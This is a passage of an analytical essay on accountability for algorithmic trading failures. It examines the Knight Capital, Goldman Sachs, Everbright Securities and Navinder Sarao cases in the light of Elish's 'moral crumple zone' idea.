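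Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old code then processed the flag on those servers too, so more incoming orders activated Power Peg.

The staff therefore made matters worse, but the SEC did not estimate by how much or say when they attempted the repair. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the exchange was 12 per cent above average in the first minute, more than double the average by the third, and six times the average at its peak at 9:58. These figures are consistent with a repair that backfired shortly before 9:58, but they do not prove it.

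Knight's technical staff had more time than Citigroup's trader but understood much less of what was happening. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses, even without a diagnosis. But the router handled at least one per cent of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted much legitimate business. Knight had given the staff no guidance on when to disconnect it, and the SEC did not establish whether they had the authority to do so themselves. This makes it hard to say how much control they had.

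### The Market Access Rule and the chief executive's signature

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. They must keep a written description of these controls and review how well they work at least once a year. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule.

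Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule (SEC 2013). It checked orders for errors before they reached the router, so these checks could not catch orders that the router itself created. Knight also had no firm-wide financial limit that would automatically stop trading. The firm was already familiar with automatic shutdowns, since one trading group had one for certain strategies.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, sent out false price quotes on the Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

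Thomas Joyce, the chief executive, signed the certification in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. The SEC held that the certification was defective because it did not certify that the controls themselves complied. A firm can have a process for reviewing its controls and still have bad controls. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error, that Joyce had not noticed it, and that he believed he was certifying compliance.

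Better wording would not have prevented the failure. Before signing, Joyce received a report in which eight senior employees said they believed Knight complied. But Knight's first assessment under the rule had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. Staff then disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. None of this work considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was still incomplete when Joyce signed, and he knew that staff were revising it.

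A chief executive has far more power over controls than a technician, and has months rather than minutes to use it. Joyce did not know about the router's weaknesses, but he could have ordered the checks that would have revealed them. He is therefore more responsible than the technician for the missing controls, even if his signature was honest.

The SEC intended the certification partly to make senior managers responsible for reviewing the controls, but it treated Knight's defective certification as a violation by the firm. It fined Knight $12 million, censured it and required it to hire an independent consultant to examine its software development and risk controls. The SEC brought the case only against the firm, and no separate public case against Joyce or the technician appears to have followed.

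Knight's shareholders lost much more from the failure than from the fine. The share price fell by 75 per cent in two days (Rexrode, *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital*, 2012), and Knight needed $400 million from private equity firms and other brokers to survive. It merged with a rival, Getco, the following July. Joyce's departure became public two days later, and the merged company's new chief executive praised his focus on clients (Los Angeles Times, *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown*, 2013). It is not clear whether he lost the job because of the failure.

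Knight's management seems to have publicly pointed to its technical staff as the cause. The MCPmag column *Knight Capital's $440M Loss Blamed on Developers* (2012) said company officials had "pinned the blame" on software developers. A headline reposted by the Indonesian university BINUS, *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*, was harsher, but the summary under it does not quote the CEO, Joyce, using the word and mentions only that Knight had initially blamed "old dormant software". Both accounts are second-hand. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) reported that Joyce also told a conference that operational risk was the biggest threat to trading firms and that Knight would soon appoint a new risk officer. His remarks were at least an indirect admission that the problem went beyond a few programmers.

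### Allspaw's objection

John Allspaw, an engineer who specialised in running large websites, thought his colleagues were misreading the SEC's order. In *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, on the blog Kitchen Soap, he argued that the order cannot explain the failure. Much of it lists what Knight did not do: retest the code, require a second check or act on the emails. Such statements describe how the failure could have been avoided, but they do not explain why people acted as they did.

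Allspaw starts instead from the principle of "local rationality": people do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they can see at the time. The technician presumably believed that he had copied the code to all eight servers. An investigator trying to explain the failure would ask what made him think so, perhaps a dashboard or a message from the installation tool, and whether staff had learned to ignore similar emails earlier. Allspaw also sees nothing strange in the attempted repair, since going back to the last version that worked is an obvious thing to try when trouble follows an installation.

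He found a hint of local rationality only in the paragraph about the chief executive, Joyce. The SEC recorded what Joyce believed when he signed the certification, but not what the technician believed when he finished the installation. Readers therefore learn of a mitigating circumstance for the most powerful person in the story but not for the technician, one of the least powerful.

The SEC also left out the commercial pressure on the firm. The exchange's new programme was partly meant to take business away from Knight, according to *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (Gandel, 2012). The SEC had approved the programme only on 3 July, four weeks before it began, according to a footnote in the order. Knight may have rushed to get its router ready for the first day, but the SEC did not discuss whether the timetable affected the installation.

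Allspaw also raised the problem of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. He asked whether Knight's precautions would have looked as careless if the firm had lost $1,000. The rule's standard of "reasonably designed" controls is open to this bias, because nearly every engineer believes a finished system is reasonably designed until it fails.

These are good reasons not to treat the order as a full explanation, but its purpose was to decide whether Knight had broken a rule. The rule required firms to have certain controls, so the SEC listed what Knight had omitted. Allspaw accepts this, and says his complaint is about readers who use the order for other purposes.

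One commenter on Allspaw's post, signing as JC, thought he had conceded too little. JC pointed out that well before the failure, the SEC had required automatic controls, including capital limits, at the point where orders enter the market. JC is right. Every part of the rule had applied for at least eight months by August 2012, so the SEC did not need hindsight to expect a firm-wide limit. Allspaw replied that words like "appropriate" leave firms to decide where to set such limits. That is true, but Knight had no firm-wide limit capable of stopping orders.

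The charge of hindsight is stronger against the SEC's remark that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the failure. The parts of the rule that the SEC cited do not mention installing software, and a second technician can also miss a server. But the written procedures in Knight's other groups show that the firm could have thought of this precaution before the failure.

Another commenter, Richard Cook, doubted that any investigation could be objective, because investigators find the kinds of causes they already believe in and think they can change. If Cook is right, independent investigators would also have been biased, but they would at least have asked different questions. American aviation has a separate body that investigates accidents but doesn't enforce the rules. Allspaw noted that electronic trading has no equivalent, which is why the fullest account available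 is an enforcement order.

The order therefore supports the conclusion that Knight was at fault, but it does not establish whether the technician was careless. He may have lost count or relied on a tool that reported success. Allspaw wondered whether the firm had supported him or fired him, and the answer is still not public.

### Goldman Sachs's one-dollar orders

Goldman's failure came a year later, on 20 August 2013, in the market for options, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price. A Goldman program tried to match customers' options orders with the firm's own indications of interest, known as "axes". SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that an axe was not supposed to reach an exchange unless the program had paired it with a customer's order.

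Goldman had to configure its software to take over some services from an affiliated broker. The employee who configured it did not "fully understand the technical operation" of the new order flow, according to the SEC's order as quoted in Katten Muchin Rosenman's *Bridging the Week* (2015). Nobody adequately reviewed his work before it went live. The firm switched to the new system the day before the failure without telling "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the options trading group, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015).

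The misconfigured software turned axes into live orders, each priced at $1. In less than an hour, Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the exchanges. They were sell orders, so the firm was offering options for $1 that were in some cases worth far more.

Goldman had two kinds of automatic control that could have stopped the orders. One was a price check, but Goldman had set it much more loosely before the opening than during normal trading hours. The SEC (2015) found that limits similar to the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the orders. The other was a set of circuit breakers, which cut off outgoing orders when the firm was sending messages too fast. The circuit breakers worked, but an employee in Mission Control switched them off.

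The employee repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, without authorisation from the options traders. *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (Reuters, in The Star, 2015) reports that he believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the circuit breakers, and that the staff responsible for the breakers did not fully understand those policies.

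This employee had more control than the technicians at Knight, because leaving a working safeguard alone would have limited the damage. When a circuit breaker trips again after someone has reset it, a careful person asks the traders whether they meant to send so many orders. But nobody had told his unit about the new software, which would have been an obvious possible cause. The circuit breakers were also soft blocks for anyone in his position, because the firm had built them so that one person could lift them alone, and then relied on a policy it had not properly explained.

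Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had already sent, but within minutes of the opening about 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, had changed hands. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors, and the loss was $38 million. On the New York Stock Exchange's two options platforms, about 80 per cent of the mistaken contracts were cancelled, according to LaCapra and Frankel, in *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions*.

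Knight's trades, by contrast, had to stand, as Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013) pointed out two days after Goldman's error. The two firms faced similar potential losses, but Knight lost twelve times as much as Goldman. This supports Allspaw's warning about judging people by results, since the exchanges' decisions about which trades to cancel did not depend on how careful either firm's staff had been.

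In June 2015, Goldman agreed to pay $7 million, again without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also criticised the firm for calculating its use of capital only every 30 minutes and for having no automatic way to stop orders that exceeded its limit. These weaknesses had not caused the error, but they resembled one of the main faults at Knight. A New York University (NYU) database of enforcement cases lists the firm as the defendant and shows that the order included a censure.

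### Fines for the firms and leave for the staff

Goldman's employees faced consequences long before the firm did. Less than a week after the error, the *Financial Times* reported that Goldman had put four senior technology specialists on administrative leave, according to LaCapra and Frankel, but Goldman did not confirm the report. When the SEC announced its fine almost two years later, ThinkAdvisor cited an unnamed source who said that every employee directly involved had left the firm or been put on leave.

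The columnist Phil Albinus objected at once to the reported suspensions. In Advanced Trading's *Did Goldman Sachs Really Have to Discipline 4 IT Workers*, he asked why the firm had disciplined only four technology staff and not the directors and executives who had kept its technology budget tight, or whoever had approved a series of layoffs since 2008. He gave no figures for the budget or the layoffs. Later reporting lends him some support. Financial Advisor's *Wall Street's Big Banks Waging All-Out Technological Arms Race* described electronic trading in Goldman's equities business as having become "almost an afterthought".

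Goldman reportedly put the four specialists on administrative leave within days, but the finding that the firm had failed to explain its own policies took 22 months to appear. Because of this gap, anyone following the story in August 2013 would have heard about the specialists and nothing about the policies. Administrative leave is not a finding of guilt, and a firm may reasonably keep people away from its systems while it works out what they did.

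In the Katten Muchin Rosenman commentary, a lawyer guessed that Goldman, had it not settled, would have argued that its policies were reasonable though imperfect and that a few employees had violated them. If that defence had succeeded, the blame would have shifted from the firm to its staff. The lawyer also complained, much as Allspaw had, that regulators call a reasonable policy unreasonable once a failure attracts enough attention. The complaint is weak in this case because Goldman already used tighter price checks during the day, and because a policy that the responsible staff do not understand gives little protection, however well drafted.

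In both cases, the SEC described what individual employees did without naming them, and connected each mistake to something the firm had failed to provide. Knight's technician missed a server, and the firm required no second check. At Goldman, where an employee lifted the blocks, the firm had not made its policy clear. This is close to what Elish would want from an official account, except that the SEC said little about how things looked to the staff.

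These cases do not show that regulators are gentler on individuals when software is at fault. The Market Access Rule applies to brokerage firms, and the only individual it singles out is the chief executive, who must sign the certification. Rules requiring some developers of trading algorithms to register came later. The British rules in the Citigroup case also applied to firms. The official penalties look the same whether a person or a program made the first mistake, so they cannot be used to test Elish's suggestion that people blame the operator less when the machine has clearly malfunctioned.

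The reported suspensions are better evidence, and they count against that suggestion, because Goldman's software had clearly malfunctioned and staff still lost their posts, at least temporarily. Whether the suspended staff were in a moral crumple zone depends on their roles. Albinus called them "worker bees", but the *Financial Times* had described them as senior. If they included the people who approved the configuration without a proper review, or who set the loose price checks, Goldman suspended people with real control over the failure. If they only carried out the change, they may have taken the blame while their managers escaped it.

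## Everbright Securities, 2013: a faulty order system and a head of trading banned for life

On 16 August 2013, faulty software at the Chinese brokerage Everbright Securities sent 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) of unintended buy orders to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Faulty software had also caused Knight Capital's failure, but in Everbright's case the regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), punished people as well as the firm. It banned four managers from the industry for life, including Yang Jianbo, who ran the department whose system had failed.

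The regulator, the CSRC, banned Everbright's managers for what they did after the software fault. Before the market knew about the mistake, Everbright sold fund units and index futures to protect itself against a fall in prices, and the CSRC treated this as insider trading. The head of trading's ban is therefore a less clear example of a moral crumple zone than it first appears.

### Two seconds of orders

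Yang's strategic investment department traded with the firm's own money. One of its strategies used exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. When a fund tracking 180 Shanghai companies cost more than the shares it held, the department could buy the shares, exchange them for fund units and sell the units at a profit. Ouyang explains in *光大乌龙指* that a trader decided when the gap was worth exploiting, and a program then bought the whole basket.

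Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese teaching case, reproduces the review that the firm published two days after the incident. A reviewer had set the trader's limit for the day at 80 million yuan. The trader sent three batches of orders that morning, none worth more than 2 million yuan, the last at 11:02. From 11:05:08, the system generated 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds. Their total value was almost 300 times the trader's limit, and orders worth 7.27 billion yuan were executed.

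The Shanghai Composite Index jumped 5.96 per cent within about three minutes. Investors looked for a reason, and rumours spread of new government policies and of a fault at the exchange. The index fell back, then rose again before the lunch break as people bought shares on what they took to be good news.

At 11:07 the trader noticed the abnormal total on a monitoring screen, and the exchange rang at about the same time. The trader cancelled orders in bulk, shut down the program that was creating them and reported to Yang. Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) quotes a source saying the system was still producing orders and traders had to pull out the internet cable and the power cord. It is hard to say how much the trader's cancellations saved, because under its rules the exchange automatically cancelled whatever part of these orders it could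 not fill at once.

Accounts differ on what triggered the program. According to Ouyang, who teaches finance at Peking University, the trader wanted to resend part of an order and asked a programmer how the "re-order" button worked. The programmer pressed it to demonstrate. The instruction was to buy 24 missing shares, but a programming error made the system buy 24 whole baskets, each worth about a billion yuan. An Everbright executive told Caixin that the system resent orders automatically if it received no response within 150 seconds.

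Both versions fit the timing, since the last batch went out about two and a half minutes earlier. Ouyang's version also explains the size of the mistake, because 24 baskets at a billion yuan each come close to 23.4 billion. Neither version makes the trader look especially careless. On 18 August, a CSRC spokesman said investigators had not yet found any human error (*Trading mishap reveals flaws in securities sector*, China Daily, 2013).

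### Who built the system

Everbright designed the part of the trading system that generated orders, and Mecrtsoft, a Shanghai supplier, provided the part that sent them to the exchange. Everbright's program created unintended orders, and Mecrtsoft's let them through without properly checking whether the money was available. The CSRC called these faults "program call errors and quota control failure" in a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*.

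Each company blamed the other for the missing check. A source at the supplier, Mecrtsoft, told Caixin that its program was only meant to pass orders to the exchange, and that Everbright had chosen not to buy a Mecrtsoft product that could reject oversized orders. Mecrtsoft told a Chinese website that it had done exactly what the contract required. In its review, Everbright pointed to the failure in the execution program but admitted that the order-generating program was also defective.

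According to press reports cited by Zhang, investigators found that Everbright's programmers had altered the system four times during the night after the incident, possibly to make the supplier look responsible. But the programmers might have been trying to repair it, and the CSRC did not include tampering among the violations it later announced.

*Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) quotes the head of the CSRC's investigative department as saying that Everbright had begun designing the system only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. The CSRC found that the firm had tested it too little to discover the flaws. Ouyang writes that nobody had ever tested the re-order function. Mecrtsoft gives a longer timetable, about a year from first research to use, but this presumably covers only its own part.

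Everbright itself made the more serious omission by never including Yang's department in its central risk control system. A member of the investigation panel told Caixin that this system would have stopped the orders. Leaving the department out had a commercial advantage. Arbitrage profits go to whoever is fastest, and a computer engineer estimated that skipping verification more than halved the time needed to place an order. Traders at rival firms had noticed that Everbright nearly always beat them to the same shares. Managers also had little reason to slow the department down, because its revenue in 2012 was 33 times the previous year's.

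The exchange could not make up for the missing check either. The Shanghai Stock Exchange explained in its *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16* that it checked sell orders in advance but left checks on purchases to brokers and custodian banks. Each of Everbright's orders was within the exchange's rules on price and size. The average order was worth only about 900,000 yuan, so the mistake was visible only in the total.

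The published accounts do not identify who approved the system for use or who let the department trade outside the central controls. Ouyang blames senior executives for the exemption and says they, rather than the traders, bear the main responsibility. An executive at another brokerage said the trader could not have raised the 80 million yuan limit alone, because that took permission from several departments. As head of the department, Yang probably had some say in deciding when the system was ready, but it is unclear whether he personally approved it.

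### The lunch break

By 11:30, when trading stopped for lunch, Everbright owned 7.27 billion yuan of shares it did not want, bought at prices its own orders had pushed up. If they fell by 5 per cent, the firm would lose about 360 million yuan, nearly half its profit for the first six months of the year.

The usual response to such a risk is to hedge, which means taking a second position that gains when the first one loses. The department's rules required hedging when a system failure caused abnormal trading, so the trader had already sold 253 index futures before lunch. These contracts make money for the seller if the index falls. The CSRC did not treat the morning sales as insider trading.

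Senior managers decided on the afternoon hedges. Between about 11:40 and 12:40, according to the reports Zhang relays, four managers discussed what to do: Xu Haoming, the firm's president; Yang Chizhong, the assistant president who oversaw the department; Shen Shiguang, the head of finance; and Yang Jianbo. They agreed to sell more futures, convert shares into fund units and sell those too. They made Yang Jianbo responsible for carrying this out.

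By its own account, the exchange identified Everbright as the largest buyer at 11:06 and began calling the firm's managers a minute later. At noon, Everbright told the exchange that the trading system might be at fault. At 12:50, the exchange urged the firm to make a public announcement before trading resumed at 13:00.

Everbright had instead just denied a media report, published at 11:47, that attributed the jump to a 7 billion yuan mistake at the firm. Mei Jian, the board secretary, called the report groundless. Ouyang says nobody had told Mei about the error and that he was having lunch when journalists called. But the exchange says it called and texted Mei after noon to press for an investigation. If those messages reached him before he spoke to the press, he had good reason to check first.

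Everbright began selling when the market reopened at 13:00 and announced the error at about 14:20. Over the whole afternoon it sold 1.89 billion yuan of fund units and 6,877 futures. Anyone who bought from it before the announcement did not know that the morning's rise had been a mistake. Small investors who had followed Everbright in buying shares that morning were at a further disadvantage, because Chinese rules did not let them sell those shares until the next trading day. A large firm could get round this rule by converting its shares into fund units and selling those.

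By the time of the announcement, the index had lost almost all its gain. This might suggest that investors had already guessed the truth and that Everbright's information was no longer worth much. But if the market was unsure about the rumour, the firm's denial was partly to blame.

### Penalties for the hedges

The CSRC announced its penalties on 30 August 2013 and made them final in November. Xu, Shen and the two Yangs each received a life ban and a fine of 600,000 yuan, about $98,000. Mei was fined 200,000 yuan for denying the error before establishing the facts. *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (Cai, 2013) quotes a CSRC spokesman as saying that the firm should have stopped trading until the public knew the real reason the market had moved.

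The firm's penalty was also based mostly on the hedges. The CSRC calculated that Everbright had gained 87.21 million yuan from them, confiscated that sum and fined the firm five times as much. The total of 523 million yuan was the largest penalty it had ever imposed on a securities company. The regulator also found that the firm had broken the rules on internal controls. This does not seem to have affected the size of the fine, but it may have influenced another sanction. CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reported that the CSRC indefinitely barred the firm from trading on its own account, except in fixed-income securities, and from applying for new business.

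The regulator did not accuse Everbright of manipulating the market with the original buy orders, because it found no evidence that employees had placed them to make a large gain. It therefore treated those orders as an accident, though it considered the selling that followed deliberate.

Much of the press coverage blurred this distinction, and a reader could easily conclude that China had banned a manager for life because of a bug. *Everbright Securities faces fines for erroneous trading* (2013), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, described the four as employees "responsible for the abnormal trading". A photo caption accompanying Cai's article said the regulator had banned them "for a trading error", although the article gave the real reason. FinanceAsia's *China Everbright Securities shares plunge after fine* also attributed the fine to the erroneous trades,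 but it mentioned the regulator's criticism of the hedges.

Everbright appears to have acted against Yang over the fault. It suspended him within six days, before the CSRC announced any finding of insider trading. Caixin's *Everbright President Resigns after Trading Mistake* (2013) reports that the firm and the regulator were then naming his department as the source of the erroneous orders. Xu resigned as president on 22 August, shortly after the suspension, and Yang Chizhong and Mei followed at the end of the month. The early blame therefore extended beyond the department, and commentators were already criticising Xu, who had spent most of his earlier career in administrative posts, for lacking market experience.

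### Yang's lawsuit

Yang was the only one of the four to challenge the CSRC in court. He sued in February 2014 and told Ren of the South China Morning Post that he wanted first of all to protect his reputation.

His main legal argument was that a mistaken order is not inside information. In the South China Morning Post's *Everbright executive sues CSRC over punishment*, he said that nobody in the world regarded one as inside information, and that the CSRC had added mistaken orders to the definition only after the incident. He also argued that the sales followed the department's normal hedging strategy.

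The first argument is weak on substance. Inside information usually concerns a company's business, such as an unpublished profit figure, but the reason for prohibiting its use applies equally here, because Everbright traded on knowledge that would move prices and that the public did not have. Yang's complaint about fair warning is stronger, because a life ban is a severe penalty for the first person to break a rule in a way nobody had anticipated. The CSRC's own chief counsel, Huang Wei, said that nothing like this had ever happened in China's stock market and that it showed the need for better laws.

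The argument that hedging was normal strategy is stronger for the morning's hedging than for the afternoon's. A standing rule to hedge after a system failure makes sense when the failure is too small to affect the market. But this failure had moved the market, and the managers knew that when they met.

In court papers described by Cai (2014) in *Former Everbright exec goes to court*, Yang said he reported the error to the CSRC's Shanghai office and to the exchange, and later, on Everbright's instructions, told traders to hedge. He claimed that officials had known about the planned sales beforehand and had not objected, Asian Legal Business reported. He also accused the regulator of concealing records of these communications, according to the South China Morning Post's *Banned trader accuses CSRC of 'hiding evidence'*.

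The Shanghai exchange replied that his comments contained "many inaccuracies", and the futures exchange called them distorted and untrue. Neither said which claims it meant, and the CSRC controls both exchanges, so their denials are weak evidence. The Shanghai exchange's earlier chronology is more useful. It confirms that Everbright reported a possible system fault at noon, but it does not mention any discussion of hedging. It also records repeated demands for an announcement, which would be odd if officials had agreed to let the firm trade in secret.

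Even so, the exchange had to defend its own conduct. A Xinhua commentary carried in Huanqiu's *新华社八评“乌龙”事件* asked why the market had waited about three hours for the truth. It complained that the exchange's 11:44 statement that its systems were working normally had encouraged investors to think good news was behind the rise. The exchange said it could not issue a statement without verified facts and that disclosure was Everbright's duty.

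If officials knew about the hedges and kept quiet, they share some of the responsibility, and Yang's belief that he was acting lawfully would be more reasonable. But telling a regulator is different from telling the people on the other side of the trade, whom the rule was meant to protect.

The disputed issues at the April 2014 trial included whether the error was inside information, whether the hedges were insider trading and whether Yang was directly accountable for them (China Daily, 2014). The Beijing No 1 Intermediate People's Court ruled against him that December (Cai, 2014, *Court rejects plea against CSRC decision*). The Beijing High People's Court later upheld the ruling. Yang called this "no surprise" and said he would keep appealing (Shanghai Daily, *Court rejects appeal of former Everbright Securities executive against regulator*), but he does not appear to have won a later decision.

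News reports gave the outcome of both rulings but not the judges' reasoning. Because the courts upheld the penalties, they must at least have accepted that the CSRC could treat a firm's own mistake as inside information and could punish a manager for carrying out a decision he had made jointly with his superiors.

People who sued the CSRC also usually lost. The regulator reportedly lost only two of 24 lawsuits in 2016, according to Caixin's *Securities Regulator Loses Lawsuit on Insider Trading Case* (2018). The same High Court did rule against it in July 2018, when it cancelled a businessman's 130 million yuan fine for insider trading in an unrelated case because the evidence was insufficient and the CSRC had violated investigative procedures. But such rulings were rare enough that Yang's defeat adds only a little to the case against him.

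### Who controlled what

The argument for calling Yang a moral crumple zone begins with the software fault, without which there would have been no unwanted shares and no emergency meeting. The fault created a huge risk in two seconds, and staff had a few hours to deal with it under rules written without such a situation in mind. Under their own department's instructions, they were supposed to hedge. Yang then received the same penalty as the firm's president, although he says he was following instructions.

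The managers were under pressure, but they had considerable freedom in how to respond. They knew enough about the cause to tell the exchange at noon that the trading system might be responsible. They had an hour and a half to think while the market was closed, whereas Citigroup's trader dealt with two warning boxes in forty seconds. They also had a lawful alternative, which the exchange was urging them to take. Wu Xiaoling, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told China Daily that the firm should have admitted its mistake immediately and hedged afterwards.

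That would have been more expensive, because prices would probably have fallen as soon as Everbright admitted the error. But this is why hedging first was unfair to the buyers. The managers passed part of the cost of their firm's mistake on to people who could not have known about it. The evidence therefore supports treating the bans as punishment for a decision the managers controlled, even if a permanent ban was excessive.

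Yang's share of the blame is less certain. He sat in the meeting and ran the team that made the trades. He could have refused to take part, but perhaps could not have stopped the trades, because two of the other three were his superiors and could presumably have given the order to his traders themselves. An anonymous hedge fund manager told China Daily that Yang's penalty was too heavy and that more people should have been held responsible. In his own defence, however, Yang maintained that the hedges were proper, which suggests that he would have supported them without being told to.

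As for the fault itself, the people nearest to the machine were the trader and, if Ouyang's account is right, the programmer who pressed the button. Neither could have stopped 26,082 orders in two seconds, and neither appears to have received a public penalty. This counts against Elish's expectation that the nearest operator will be held responsible, but it roughly fits her Therac-25 example, since the system had plainly malfunctioned and the regulator said so within two days.

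Elish's second claim, that blaming people diverts attention from those who designed and managed the system, fits this case somewhat better. The CSRC described the software's defects openly, so it did not protect the technology's reputation. But its cases against individuals concerned the hedges and Mei's denial. Whoever allowed Yang's department to trade outside the firm's risk controls had more influence over the fault than the trader did. That person may have been among the four who were banned, but none of them was banned for allowing it.

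## Navinder Sarao and Jian Wu: people accused of misusing algorithms they could change

Most of the people blamed in the earlier cases worked with systems whose limits someone else had set. Navinder Sarao, a British futures trader, and Jian Wu, a researcher at the New York hedge fund Two Sigma, could change the algorithms, and American prosecutors accused both of doing so to deceive others. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. The charges against Wu had not been tested in court when prosecutors announced them in September 2025.

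A person who redesigns an algorithm to cheat has plenty of control over it. Asking who designed the system, one of the four questions about control, is enough to show that the moral crumple zone does not cover the cheating. But prosecutors also linked Sarao to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, over which he had much less control, and Two Sigma had known for years that its staff could change its models without approval.

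### The sell order of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint staff report that October. Its summary, printed in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with a large sell order in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

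A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in prices. At 2:32 p.m. New York time it gave the order to an algorithm set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm's target for the next was 1,800. The target doubled if trading doubled, even when the extra volume came from the same contracts passing back and forth.

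High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another, which raised trading volume. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Other buyers had almost disappeared. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

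Someone at the fund company chose those settings when better ones were available. The company had handled an earlier order of at least the same size by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold the whole order in about 20 minutes. Leaving out a price limit on such a volatile day looks careless. But the official summary does not say whether the person understood how the volume setting would behave when volume stopped reflecting real demand, or whether anyone was watching the order.

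That person is the nearest thing to an overseer in the official account, but largely escaped public blame. The report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported the firm's statement that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. No regulator appears to have penalised the firm for the order, and MarketWatch blamed an algorithm in its headline. This counts against Elish's expectation that the human closest to a sudden, public failure will take the blame.

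The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the order's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the algorithm was selling. CME had reason to defend a customer and its own market, and a daily total is a poor measure of pressure during a few minutes when buyers were scarce. The official figures provide a better argument against treating the order as the sole cause. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so during the next six minutes, when prices were mostly rising. Heavy selling did much less harm once buyers had returned. On the day the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

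### Sarao's algorithm

In April 2015, British police arrested Sarao at the request of the United States. He traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. Prosecutors accused him mainly of spoofing and said he had contributed to the 2010 flash crash. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them, so that other traders see supply or demand that is not real. For example, a spoofer can display large sell orders, buy at the lower price that results and then cancel the sell orders.

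Sarao had plenty of control over his software. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent LaBerta (2015) quoted June 2009 emails in which Sarao asked a software company for a "cancel if close function" that would withdraw an order whenever the market approached it. He also wanted to place several orders at different prices with one click. That November he asked for the underlying code so he could "play around with creating new versions".

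The resulting program usually placed four to six sell orders at once, each for hundreds of contracts, in a market where the average order was for seven. It priced them a few steps above the lowest sell offer. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to fill them, because the program moved them all whenever the market moved. LaBerta found that Sarao placed most of his genuine orders through a different program.

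On 6 May 2010, Sarao kept such a stack in the market from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. It grew from 3,000 contracts to 3,600, and his orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders waiting on the exchange during that time. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also placed 135 smaller sell orders and cancelled all but three. The CFTC (2015), which brought a civil case alongside the criminal one, estimated the stack's downward pressure at close to $200 million. Both authorities alleged that he had contributed to the shortage of buy orders relative to sell orders, and so to the crash.

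When exchanges asked questions, Sarao said he traded by hand. In July 2010 he told a German exchange that he entered and deleted every order himself, and in 2014 he described himself to British regulators as "an old school point and click prop trader". He passed off the program's work as his own because fast manual trading looked less suspicious than a program built to avoid trades.

The exchange and Sarao's broker could also have stopped it. In March 2010, six weeks before the crash, the exchange told the broker that Sarao had generated 1,613 error messages in five minutes, apparently because other traders were trying to trade against orders that were already gone. The broker's compliance staff saw that he was using an automated program to delete huge numbers of orders, and a colleague told him this was not allowed. Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what "the high frequency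 geeks" did all day. By the CFTC's account, he was still spoofing in April 2015. The exchange and the broker lacked the evidence investigators later assembled, but they knew enough to have looked more closely.

### The plea and the sentence

In November 2016, days after the High Court in London refused his appeal against extradition, Sarao pleaded guilty in Chicago to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The fraud count covered his trading from 2009 to 2014, and the spoofing count concerned five orders on one morning in March 2014. Prosecutors agreed to drop the other 20 counts, including ten of price manipulation.

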